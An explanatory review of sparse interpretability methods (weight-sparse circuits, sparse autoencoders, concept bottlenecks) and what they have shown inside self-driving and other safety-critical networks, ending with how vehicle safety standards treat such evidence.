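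The bracket circuit provides better evidence of understanding, because it led to a prediction about new inputs. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100, which is less than the 0.1 that a single open bracket gives over 10. The circuit should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An auditor would want results like this, where someone finds a failure by reading the network and then confirms it by running the network.

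### Smaller circuits at equal loss

The team compared circuits on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts code in general. When the team removed only the nodes in a circuit, performance on its task collapsed, so the model needed those nodes for that task.

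To study the trade-off, researchers plotted pretraining loss against circuit size for models of different sizes and sparsity. They call the best available combinations the capability-interpretability frontier.

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training data | Better | Generally larger |

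At a fixed size, making a model sparser trades capability for interpretability. A larger model eases this trade-off because a wider network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. But so far, Gao and colleagues have found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Why equal loss is not equal cost

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. The fastest hardware multiplies zeros too, so if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted. Software that skips the zeros can't use the units of Nvidia's H100 chip built for dense matrices, which perform about 989 trillion operations a second. It has to use the rest of the chip, which performs only about 60 trillion, roughly 16 times fewer. Training also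 has to compute gradients for weights that are zero, in case they should become nonzero again.

A comparison at equal loss therefore allows the sparse model at least 100 times as much compute as the dense one. With the same compute, the dense model could be much larger and more accurate. The experiment supports Rudin's claim only if the amount of compute doesn't matter.

If a dense driving network took 10 milliseconds to process a frame, a sparse one that needed 100 times as much computation would take a second on the same hardware, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 14 metres in that time. Better software could narrow the gap, but the team expects that unstructured sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost". He also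 describes having to train a new model as a downside that the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

The 16-fold figure depends on pruning, which can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

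Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model should follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit that was more than 95 percent accurate, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

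In another test, the model had to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun in these cases.

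Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which made circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not fault sparse training itself. The criticism doesn't affect the bracket prediction, because Gao and colleagues tested it on the unpruned model. The size comparison is less certain, and Drori recommends repeating it with a pruning method that preserves how the model works.

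Even a faithful circuit may cover only one wording of a task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that language models use different circuits for the same task when the wording changes. They hoped that sparse training would force a model to use one circuit for every wording, but found no strong evidence that it does. If driving networks also use different circuits for variations of the same task, an auditor who finds a circuit for detecting pedestrians on crossings might learn little about how the network detects pedestrians between parked cars.

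It is also unclear how tangled ordinary models are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits of ordinary neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE latents, if researchers measure the neurons before the layer mixes their outputs. This weakens the case for SAEs more than the case for sparse training, because the paper compares neurons with SAE latents.

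### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters anywhere in the training data, so they didn't have to choose tasks.

1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to a language model and ask for a rule, written as a short Python function, that describes them. Collect about 100 candidates.
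3. Set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. This share is the recovery.
4. Do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. This share is the inverse.

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of positions. Without the limit on positions, the rule "always" would have a recovery of 1.

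The study covered the code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the ordinary dense model Pythia-70M. The percentages below exclude zero weights.

| Model | Pass on one new text | Pass reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a version of the study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These ranges match the column for one new text, so the best figure falls by more than half under the stricter test.

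The dense story model is the most useful control because it has the same architecture as the sparse one but no limit on its weights. The two models may still differ in loss. The sparse model has only about 2 percent of its weights left, so each one probably has a larger effect, and a weight with almost no effect is hard to describe. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in how much individual weights matter rather than in how clear their roles are. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

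They conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but it is a majority only because they count the parameters that are zero. About 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model fail the strict test. Some may fail because the rules can't easily express meaning or context beyond a few neighbouring words. Most of the successful rules are simple checks, such as whether a token is a number, and they describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

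### Why ordinary pruning is not enough

Engineers have long removed weights to make networks smaller and faster. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues cut the number of weights in AlexNet, an image classifier, to about a ninth with no loss of accuracy. Pruning a driving network for efficiency would also help auditors if it made the network easier to understand.

Efficient pruning usually leaves far too many connections to interpret. Removing 90 percent of the inputs to a neuron with 2,048 still leaves about 205. A number-detecting neuron that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined in the sparse code model had nine inputs.

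Pruning also doesn't add neurons. In the earlier example, two neurons stored a sign along (1, 0), a car along (−½, √3/2) and a wet road along (−½, −√3/2). Removing the two smallest nonzero weights, both −½, leaves the first neuron responding only to the sign. But the second neuron is still positive for a car and negative for a wet road, so the two still cancel when they appear together. Removing more weights can't give three features a neuron each when there are only two neurons. Gao and colleagues avoid this limit by widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant.

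Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, go further and claim that extreme sparsity destroys interpretable features. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. They reduced the number of active latents in an SAE from 500 to 50 instead of pruning weights. On two sets of simple artificial images, this left 34 and 63 percent of the latents dead. The images varied in only five or six properties, so many of the 8,192 latents may have had nothing to represent. The paper's tables also give two different counts of specialised latents for the same condition, 1,188 and 328.

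Training an existing model further can achieve more than deleting weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used further training to make attention connections sparse while keeping performance. The resulting circuits shared only about 40 to 50 percent of their connections with those of the original GPT-2. This difference is acceptable if the developer deploys the new model, but an auditor couldn't use the new circuits to explain the original model.

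### Bridges to an existing network

Sparse models take too much compute to replace large dense ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a fixed dense model and linked the two with bridges, which translate activations between them before every attention and MLP step. An encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back.

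Besides the usual loss for predicting code, training penalises differences between the translated activations and the real ones, and changes in output when one model takes over from the other partway through. For example, if the dense model runs the first two layers and the sparse model finishes, the output should stay close to the dense model's. Training covers only runs that switch once, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every step in the run.

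The researchers then edited the sparse model and used a bridge to transfer each edit to the dense model. Changing a quote-type channel from "double" to "single" made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. Changing a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon moved the dense model's prediction in the right direction, but less steeply.

The team made only two edits, both to hand-picked channels in one four-layer model. The edits show that the bridges carry some usable information, but not that both models compute the answer in the same way. A bridge is itself a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse model's channels, so it can also miss or distort features. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest bridging only a narrow set of important cases in a large model, which would save computation.

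Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, propose a method that takes less compute and needs no second model. They approximate each dense weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices, then look for circuits among the new units between A and B. At the same fidelity to the original model, this gave smaller circuits than the alternatives they tried. They tested it on models with up to 27 billion weights (Qwen3.5-27B), far beyond the scale of the bridges. However, smaller circuits don't guarantee that the units are meaningful.

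### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

A developer can also keep the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active, as a TopK SAE does with latents. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 could be active at a time.

They scored 100 neurons with the usual description test, where guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866. A dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, and a dense model with equally wide layers scored 0.667, so width alone doesn't explain the difference. The sparse model needed MLP layers eight times as wide to reach equal loss. This is a much smaller drawback than that of sparse weights, but the benefit is also smaller, because each neuron still connects to every channel.

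This model also provides a better check on SAEs than artificial data does, because each MLP layer's output is exactly a sum of 8 directions from a known set of 8,192. The researchers trained an SAE on one layer's outputs, using the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. The average cosine between a true direction and its closest match was only 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for a random dictionary. A transcoder, which has a similar design but predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The SAE therefore did poorly on a trained language model that has an exact sparse code with mostly readable units.

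### Concept bottlenecks in vision

Vision researchers can build in interpretability more directly by choosing the concepts in advance. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed under that name in 2020, first predicts named concepts from the image and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape before naming the species. A person can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes.

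How much accuracy is lost depends on the task and the training method. When identifying 200 bird species from photographs, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network was about 82.5 percent accurate. A bottleneck model that learned concepts and species together reached about 80 percent, and one that learned them separately reached about 76 percent. On grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary one.

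These models need people to label every concept. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this by having a language model propose the concepts and an image-and-text model detect them. Their version was 72 percent accurate on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, compared with 76 percent for the ordinary network. This loss of accuracy is moderate, and the method adds far less computation than weight-sparse training does.

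However, a bottleneck's scores can carry information that their labels don't describe. Suppose a traffic-sign model gives "red border" a score of 0.97 for every stop sign and 0.91 for every yield sign. Both scores mean that the border is red, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the signs apart. Researchers call this leakage, and it can raise accuracy while making the explanation false. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

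Traffic signs suit the method well because regulations define their shapes, colours and symbols. No such list exists for everything that a driving network can encounter on a road. If its designers forget to include "mattress on the carriageway", a strict bottleneck can represent the mattress only through other concepts, or not at all. An SAE might find a feature that nobody thought to name.

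## What sparse features have shown inside driving models and other safety-critical networks

Researchers have trained SAEs on at least four driving models and found latents for things like left turns and cars ahead. Many of these latents are easy to recognise, but there is much less evidence that a model's decisions depend on them in the way their labels suggest.

### How driving models choose a path

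Many self-driving systems split the work into modules. A perception module locates other road users, a prediction module forecasts where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path for the car. Wayformer is a widely used design for the prediction module. It doesn't take camera images. Its input is a bird's-eye description of the scene, with the recent movements of one target vehicle and its neighbours, the lane markings and the traffic lights. An encoder compresses this into a list of numbers called the scene embedding, and a decoder turns the embedding into several possible futures:

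p(future | scene) ≈ π₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each μ is a predicted path, Σ is the uncertainty around it, and π is its probability. Near a junction, for example, the model might give a straight path a probability of 0.6 and a left turn 0.4.

An end-to-end model does all of this in one network. It takes camera images, the car's own recent motion and a navigation command (left, right or straight), and outputs a path for the car. The end-to-end models discussed here score many candidate paths and pick the best. One of them, GTRS, has a separate output, or head, for each criterion, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. Another, iPAD, predicts a single overall score.

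### A left-turn latent in Wayformer

In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues trained a Wayformer with half the usual depth and width on four public driving datasets. They then trained a TopK SAE on its scene embeddings. The SAE had 49,152 latents, four per embedding dimension, with 128 active at a time.

Putting the SAE into the model moved its predictions by an average of 26 centimetres, while the model's average error against the paths vehicles actually took was 135 centimetres. The reconstruction looks faithful by this measure, but the measure can understate changes because it takes the distance from the original model's most probable path to the closest path predicted with the SAE, however improbable that path has become. If the SAE swapped the probabilities in the junction example, so that the left turn got 0.6, the straight path would still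 be among the predictions and the measured deviation would be zero, even though the model now expected a left turn. The average could also hide large changes in a few scenes.

Only 26,999 of the latents ever fired, and the other 45 percent were dead. Motzkus and colleagues took dead latents as a sign that the dictionary was large enough, but that inference is shaky because a constant offset in the activations can kill latents in a dictionary of any size.

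The researchers labelled latents by eye from the scenes that activated them most strongly, because they had no automatic labeller for abstract traffic diagrams. The top scenes for latent 6958 all showed left turns. Latent 7828 seemed to mark a slight right turn that follows the lane, and latent 21952 seemed to mark dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement. Motzkus and colleagues warn that some latents have no distinct property that people can name, and that checking every latent by hand is tedious and costly. At one minute each, a person would need 450 hours to check the live latents.

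Latent 23899 responded to a single scenario, which the researchers read as a sign of overfitting. Driving datasets contain many frames of the same junction taken moments apart, so the scenes that activate such a latent most strongly will look alike, and an auditor could easily mistake it for a feature with one clear meaning. The auditor could guard against this by requiring those scenes to come from different drives.

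Raising the left-turn latent in random scenes also shifted the predictions towards left turns, and moved them much further than changing other latents did. This is good evidence that the decoder treats the latent's direction as "turn left", but it doesn't explain why the model predicts a left turn in any given scene. The SAE sits after the encoder, so the latent may hold a forecast that the encoder has already made. An auditor would still have to find out what switches the latent on, such as the lane markings, the vehicle's recent path or a gap in the traffic. Motzkus and colleagues also see a security risk, because someone who found an input that triggers the latent could steer the prediction.

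### Decomposing each candidate path

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied the same approach to GTRS and iPAD. They placed the SAE just before the scoring module, where the network holds one vector for each candidate path. The SAE decomposes each path separately, so the same junction can activate different latents for turning left and going straight.

They combined several kinds of evidence to label the latents:

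- They looked at the scenes that activated each latent most strongly.
- They grouped latents that fired in similar scenes, which gave groups for intersections and lane markings, for following other vehicles and for straight roads.
- They traced latents back to the camera pixels, which produced heat maps.
- They removed one input at a time, such as a single camera, and checked which latents changed.

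Several latents fired for a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. In one scene, GTRS chose a path that went straight, although latent 162, which responds to yellow markings at left turns, fired strongly and lowered that path's score. An auditor who looked only at which latents were active would not see that detecting a possible left turn had counted against going straight.

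Motzkus and Bernhard caution against trusting the heat maps too far. A latent for lighting or weather has no particular location in the image, and some latents respond to the car's speed rather than to the image. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also tend to produce false highlights in the middle of the picture.

Removing iPAD's rear camera changed none of the latents, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera, so the model apparently doesn't use the rear view. This may be the study's most useful finding for an auditor, but it didn't require an SAE. Switching off the camera and comparing the chosen paths would have shown the same thing.

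### The car ahead and the traffic light

To connect latents with the scoring heads of GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard used a form of circuit analysis:

1. For each latent and head, they multiplied the latent's distance from its average strength by the gradient of the head's score. This gives a quick estimate of the latent's influence.
2. For the most promising latents, they measured the effect directly, by setting the latent to its average and running the heads again.
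3. For each head, they kept the latents whose effect exceeded a set fraction of the largest effect on that head.

The measured effect in step 2 is

effect of latent i on head h = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

where f is the head's score for a path with latent strengths z.

When they applied this to the "car ahead" group, every head responded to it. Some of these links make sense, since a car ahead limits how far one can drive. As it should, the group also had a much stronger influence on the two collision heads for candidate paths that would hit the car ahead.

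The surprising link was from latent 58, another "car ahead" latent, to the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute it to a correlation in the data. A car close in front is often part of a queue at a junction, so the network uses the car as evidence about the light.

This is plausible, and an auditor would want to know about such a shortcut, because a car may reach a red light first, with no car ahead of it. But the evidence has gaps. The threshold in step 3 is relative to the largest effect on each head. If the researchers took that maximum over the selected group only, every head was bound to be linked to at least one "car ahead" latent, however small the effect. They also used only the ten scenes that activated each latent most strongly, where its influence is likely to be greatest. The label is uncertain too, because if those scenes showed queues at lights, latent 58 might respond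 to the whole situation instead of to the car.

Editing the images, for example to remove the car but leave the light, could distinguish these explanations. The shortcut did little harm to the model's benchmark performance, as it scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights. A benchmark with more red lights and empty lanes might give a different result.

### Better reconstruction, worse driving

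Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve SAEs on GTRS, inserted each one into the model and measured how well the model then drove on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The driving score combines all the criteria and runs from 0 to 1. GTRS scored 0.524 without an SAE. The table shows seven of the twelve SAEs.

| SAE | Latents | Active at once | Explained variance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
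| TopK | 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| TopK | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 99.6% | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 87.3% | 0.151 |

Doubling the size of the smallest TopK dictionary improved reconstruction but made the driving clearly worse. GTRS drove worse with the TopK SAE that had the best reconstruction, at 99.5 percent, than with either of the larger ones. This may be partly because GTRS chooses among many similar paths, so a small error in a direction that the heads rely on can change which path it selects.

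Explained variance still tracks the driving score. Their rank correlation is about 0.92 across all twelve SAEs, and 0.80 among the nine that explain at least 96 percent of the variance. An auditor can use explained variance to reliably identify terrible SAEs, but not to choose between two good ones. Checking whether an SAE preserves driving requires measuring the driving itself. The scores also come without a spread over repeated training runs, so some of the reversals between the two rankings could be noise.

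### Removing three latents

The study's main result is that GTRS drove better when Motzkus and Bernhard set latents 177, 59 and 71 to zero in every scene. The circuit analysis had suggested that latent 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and latents 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it.

| Measure | SAE, nothing removed | Three latents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
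| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |

The edited model also beat the original GTRS, by about 0.07. With this small edit, its shortfall from a perfect score fell by two thirds for collisions and by half for staying on the drivable area.

The car also made 16 percent less progress. A model that picks shorter, slower paths will usually hit fewer things and leave the road less often, and the paper's examples show moderate paths replacing risky, fast ones. Since GTRS has a separate head for progress, a developer might get a similar trade-off by giving that head less weight. Without testing that, it's hard to tell whether the edit removed a mistake or just made the car more cautious.

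The researchers also did not run a control in which they removed three random latents. This matters because reconstructing the activations imperfectly can raise the score by itself. The TopK SAE with 1,024 latents and 128 active scored 0.552 with nothing removed, which is 0.028 above the original model. Some of the improvement from the edit may have the same cause.

Motzkus and Bernhard also do not describe using separate data to choose the latents and to test the edit. If they used the same scenes for both, the gain is probably somewhat inflated. If they chose the latents from the circuit analysis and not by trying out combinations, I expect this overlap to matter less than the missing control, because choosing three latents leaves little room to memorise a whole benchmark.

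The study also does not describe what latents 177, 59 and 71 respond to, which limits what the result shows about interpretability. The researchers chose these latents for their effect on the heads, which they could also have measured for ordinary neurons. The edit shows that an SAE can be useful for changing a model, but making the edit did not require understanding any feature.

Motzkus and Bernhard describe the outcome as improved closed-loop behaviour, where each driving decision changes what the car sees next, but they also call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark. Testing the edited model in closed-loop driving would settle whether it is safer.

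### Dictionaries that are neither wide nor very sparse

The edited SAE had 256 latents, a quarter of which (64) were active at once. Motzkus and Bernhard say that a suitable layer should ideally have about 256 dimensions, but they don't give the actual layer's width. If it is 256, the SAE has no more latents than the layer has dimensions, although their own definition of an SAE requires more.

| Model | Layer width | Latents | Active at once |
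|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 12,288 | 49,152 | 128 (0.3%) |
| GTRS | ideally 256 | 256 | 64 (25%) |
| SMTS | 384 | 384 | 24 (6%) |

(SMTS is a one-camera planner from another study, described below.)

A dictionary no wider than the layer can't separate more features than the layer has dimensions. If GTRS stores features in superposition, this SAE has to merge or omit some of them. It can still be useful, since it may find better axes than the neurons. But its results are weak evidence about whether the network has the kind of sparse code superposition would require.

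The layer in the GTRS study may be fairly simple. In the smallest dictionary, about 59 of the 64 latents were alive, and they explained 96.5 percent of the variance. Principal component analysis could match that figure, because 59 principal components explain at least as much variance as any other 59 directions. The SAE does add some sparsity, since it uses only 16 latents at a time.

The researchers kept the dictionary small because the NAVSIM scenes come from a limited number of drives, and they worried that a large dictionary would memorise the scenes, as latent 23899 apparently did in Wayformer. They also preferred the 256-latent SAE because it was best at giving the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command their own latents. The average correlation between each quantity and the latent that tracked it most closely was 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the TopK SAE with the best driving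 performance. But an auditor already knows these quantities, because they are inputs to the model. A dictionary that separates them well may still be poor at distinguishing a cyclist from a parked motorbike.

Unlike the traffic-sign study, none of the driving studies retrained the network itself under different settings, so they don't show whether training it differently would have made the latents clearer.

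### How much the latents owe to the camera

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, examined their own planner, SMTS, which uses a single front camera. It represents the driving situation as one vector of 384 numbers. The vector initially encodes the car's last four seconds of motion and the navigation command, and four transformer blocks then add information from the image. The planner uses the final vector to generate 50 candidate five-second paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error.

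The researchers trained an SAE on the final vector and grouped latents that tended to fire in the same scenes. The four resulting groups corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the navigation command with 98.3 percent accuracy.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the command is one of the inputs that the vector starts with. Straight driving also dominates the data. Accuracy was 99.8 percent for straight driving but 92.9 percent for left turns and 86.4 percent for right turns.

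Gagvani and colleagues tested whether the latents simply repeat these inputs. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three commands and with two histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 metres per second. The image accounted for about a third of the variation in the latents, either alone or in combination with the other inputs. The other two thirds came from the command and history alone. The split depends on which inputs the researchers chose to vary, and going from a standstill to 6 metres per second is a big change. Still, much of what these latents represent is probably about the car itself rather than the scene.

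To find latents for particular things in the scene, the team used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, keeping every other input the same. In one example, a red light strongly shifted a few latents and changed the chosen path from driving on to stopping.

If those latents make the planner stop, raising them directly should make it brake. For the latents that responded most to each edit, the direction of the effect on braking matched in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.17, so a latent's response to the edit accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement moderate, though "weak" would be fairer, and they acknowledge that some latents that respond to the image don't translate cleanly into braking. An auditor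 who found a latent that activates for red lights could hardly predict from this how it affects braking.

Labels based on top scenes can mislead in the same way. The latent with the strongest reliable effect on braking, number 137, belongs to the group for fast straight driving. The team also compared how each latent normally varies with the sharpness of a turn to the effect of raising that latent, and the directions agreed for only 40 percent of latents.

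Faulty edits may explain some of the weak agreement. In one picture, the editing method warped the scene and deleted parked cars. The researchers also count as an editing failure a case in which a clearly visible new stop sign barely shortened the planned path, but that could just as well be a failure of the planner. Their response figures average over "successful edits". If an edit had to change the path to count as successful, those averages leave out scenes where the path stayed the same, which an auditor would want to see.

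The team also used the latents to improve the planner. They trained three versions of a small adapter to correct the scores of the 50 paths. Each version took different inputs from the planner.

| Adapter reads | Reduction in path error |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2.74% |
| Activations through a new encoder, trained with the adapter | 2.86% |
| SAE latents | 3.44% |

The SAE computes its latents from the raw activations, so they can make the information in those activations easier to use but cannot add to it. The planner's average error was 1.40 metres, which the SAE version reduced by about 5 centimetres and the raw version by about 4. With one result for each version and no repeated runs, a one-centimetre difference is weak evidence that sparse latents are a better interface. All three adapters did show that the planner's vector holds information its own scorer does not use.

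### Where the evidence is and what the network uses

A smaller study outside driving shows more clearly the gap between a latent's label and its effect. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2 percent accuracy on test images. The classifier's last stage divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid and represents each square with 768 numbers. An SAE with 8,192 latents explained 99.8 percent of the variance in those numbers.

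Sharma picked eight latents with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, but none matched its theme perfectly. The landing-gear latents sometimes fired on engines, and for three of the eight, all of the top 50 image patches came from a single aircraft family. A latent described as "rear landing gear, Boeing 737 only" could be detecting either landing gear or the Boeing 737.

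Sharma then compared two ways of removing what a latent had detected. The first blurred the image around the square where the latent fired most. The second left the image unchanged and set the latent to zero over the whole grid.

| Intervention | Drop in the correct family's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the latent's region (3 × 3 squares) | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
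| Set the latent to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random latent to zero everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

The latents identified parts of the image that mattered to the classifier, but the classifier depended little on the latents themselves. Sharma concludes that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over many latents and locations. This fits the results, because blurring nine squares also removes what dozens of other latents respond to.

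Both controls are weaker than they look. A random region is more likely to contain sky, so blurring it would do less harm even if the SAE had learned nothing specific about aircraft. A random latent is probably already off in most images, so setting it to zero would change nothing in them. A fairer control would remove a different latent that was equally active. Sharma also doesn't report how many latents are active at once, so the explained variance is hard to judge.

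The result matters for driving because GTRS also has several overlapping latents for a car ahead. If an auditor switched off one of them and the model still braked, the others might have caused the braking. Sharma suggests removing related latents together, which would be a better test in both settings.

### Concepts named in advance

Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional chose the concepts first and then made the planner use them. Their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted a concept classifier into the middle of an existing planner. The classifier predicts concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and the last part of the planner must use these predictions when choosing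 a path. The team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled scenes and trained the system to imitate the original planner so that the car would drive as before.

This is close to the concept bottlenecks that other researchers have used for birds and knee X-rays. It gives a stronger guarantee than an SAE added afterwards, because the concepts are part of the computation that produces the decision and so can't be labels for something the planner ignores. They could still suffer from leakage.

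Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people, which none of the SAE studies did. They put the system in a Motional robotaxi on a private track with a safety driver. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed it had detected the cyclist, but the concepts showed that it hadn't. The planner wasn't properly configured to detect cyclists and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because its separate emergency braking took over at close range. In larger online studies based on real situations from Las Vegas streets, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

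The cyclist case is the best example so far of safe-looking behaviour that hid a dangerous fault. An engineer could also have found the fault by comparing the planned path with the braking log, but the safety driver didn't have that log to hand. The case also shows an advantage of named concepts over SAE latents. If a classifier trained on millions of labelled scenes doesn't detect a cyclist in plain view, something is probably wrong, whereas the lack of an active cyclist latent may only mean that the SAE split the concept up or missed it.

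The drawback, as with other concept bottlenecks, is that this approach needs labelled examples. Motional expects operators of drones and surgical robots to need ways of understanding their systems too, but labelled examples on this scale may be much harder to collect in those fields.

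## What a safety audit can and cannot conclude from sparse features

Several of the main safety rules for road vehicles require a manufacturer to give a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe. None requires the manufacturer to show that a network's internal features make sense to a person, but a manufacturer could offer sparse features as part of the argument. An assessor would then have to decide how much those features prove.

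### What vehicle rules require of a learned component

| Rule | What it covers | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | Silent |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough | Not required, but usable in the analysis |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Not required, but allowed as evidence |
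| UL 4600 | The safety case for autonomous products | Not required, but allowed as evidence |
| UN rules on automated driving | Approval and monitoring of driving systems | Not required, but the safety case has room for it |
| EU AI Act | AI in general | No direct duty for vehicles |

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, deals with malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and the rating determines how strictly they have to develop and test the component. But a driving network can miss a cyclist without any malfunction, with its code running as written and its weights as training produced them.

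ISO 21448 fills that gap. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them, and then try to reduce the hazardous ones, including those nobody has thought of yet. Sparse features could help developers find these unknown scenarios. If the "car ahead" latent in GTRS influences the traffic-light score, the developer should test red lights with an empty lane in front, a scenario that might not have been on the list.

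ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. The developer has to argue that the AI component is safe enough, using evidence about training data, design and testing. The document treats explainability as one property that can support the argument, but doesn't require any method. UL 4600, an American standard, centres on the safety case, a structured set of claims backed by arguments and evidence. An independent assessor reviews the safety case, which has to cover a long list of topics, including machine learning, but the developer chooses the techniques. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, includes all four standards in the reading list of a UN working group on AI in vehicles. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

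The UN rules will bind manufacturers more directly. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the rules come under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which covers the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition.

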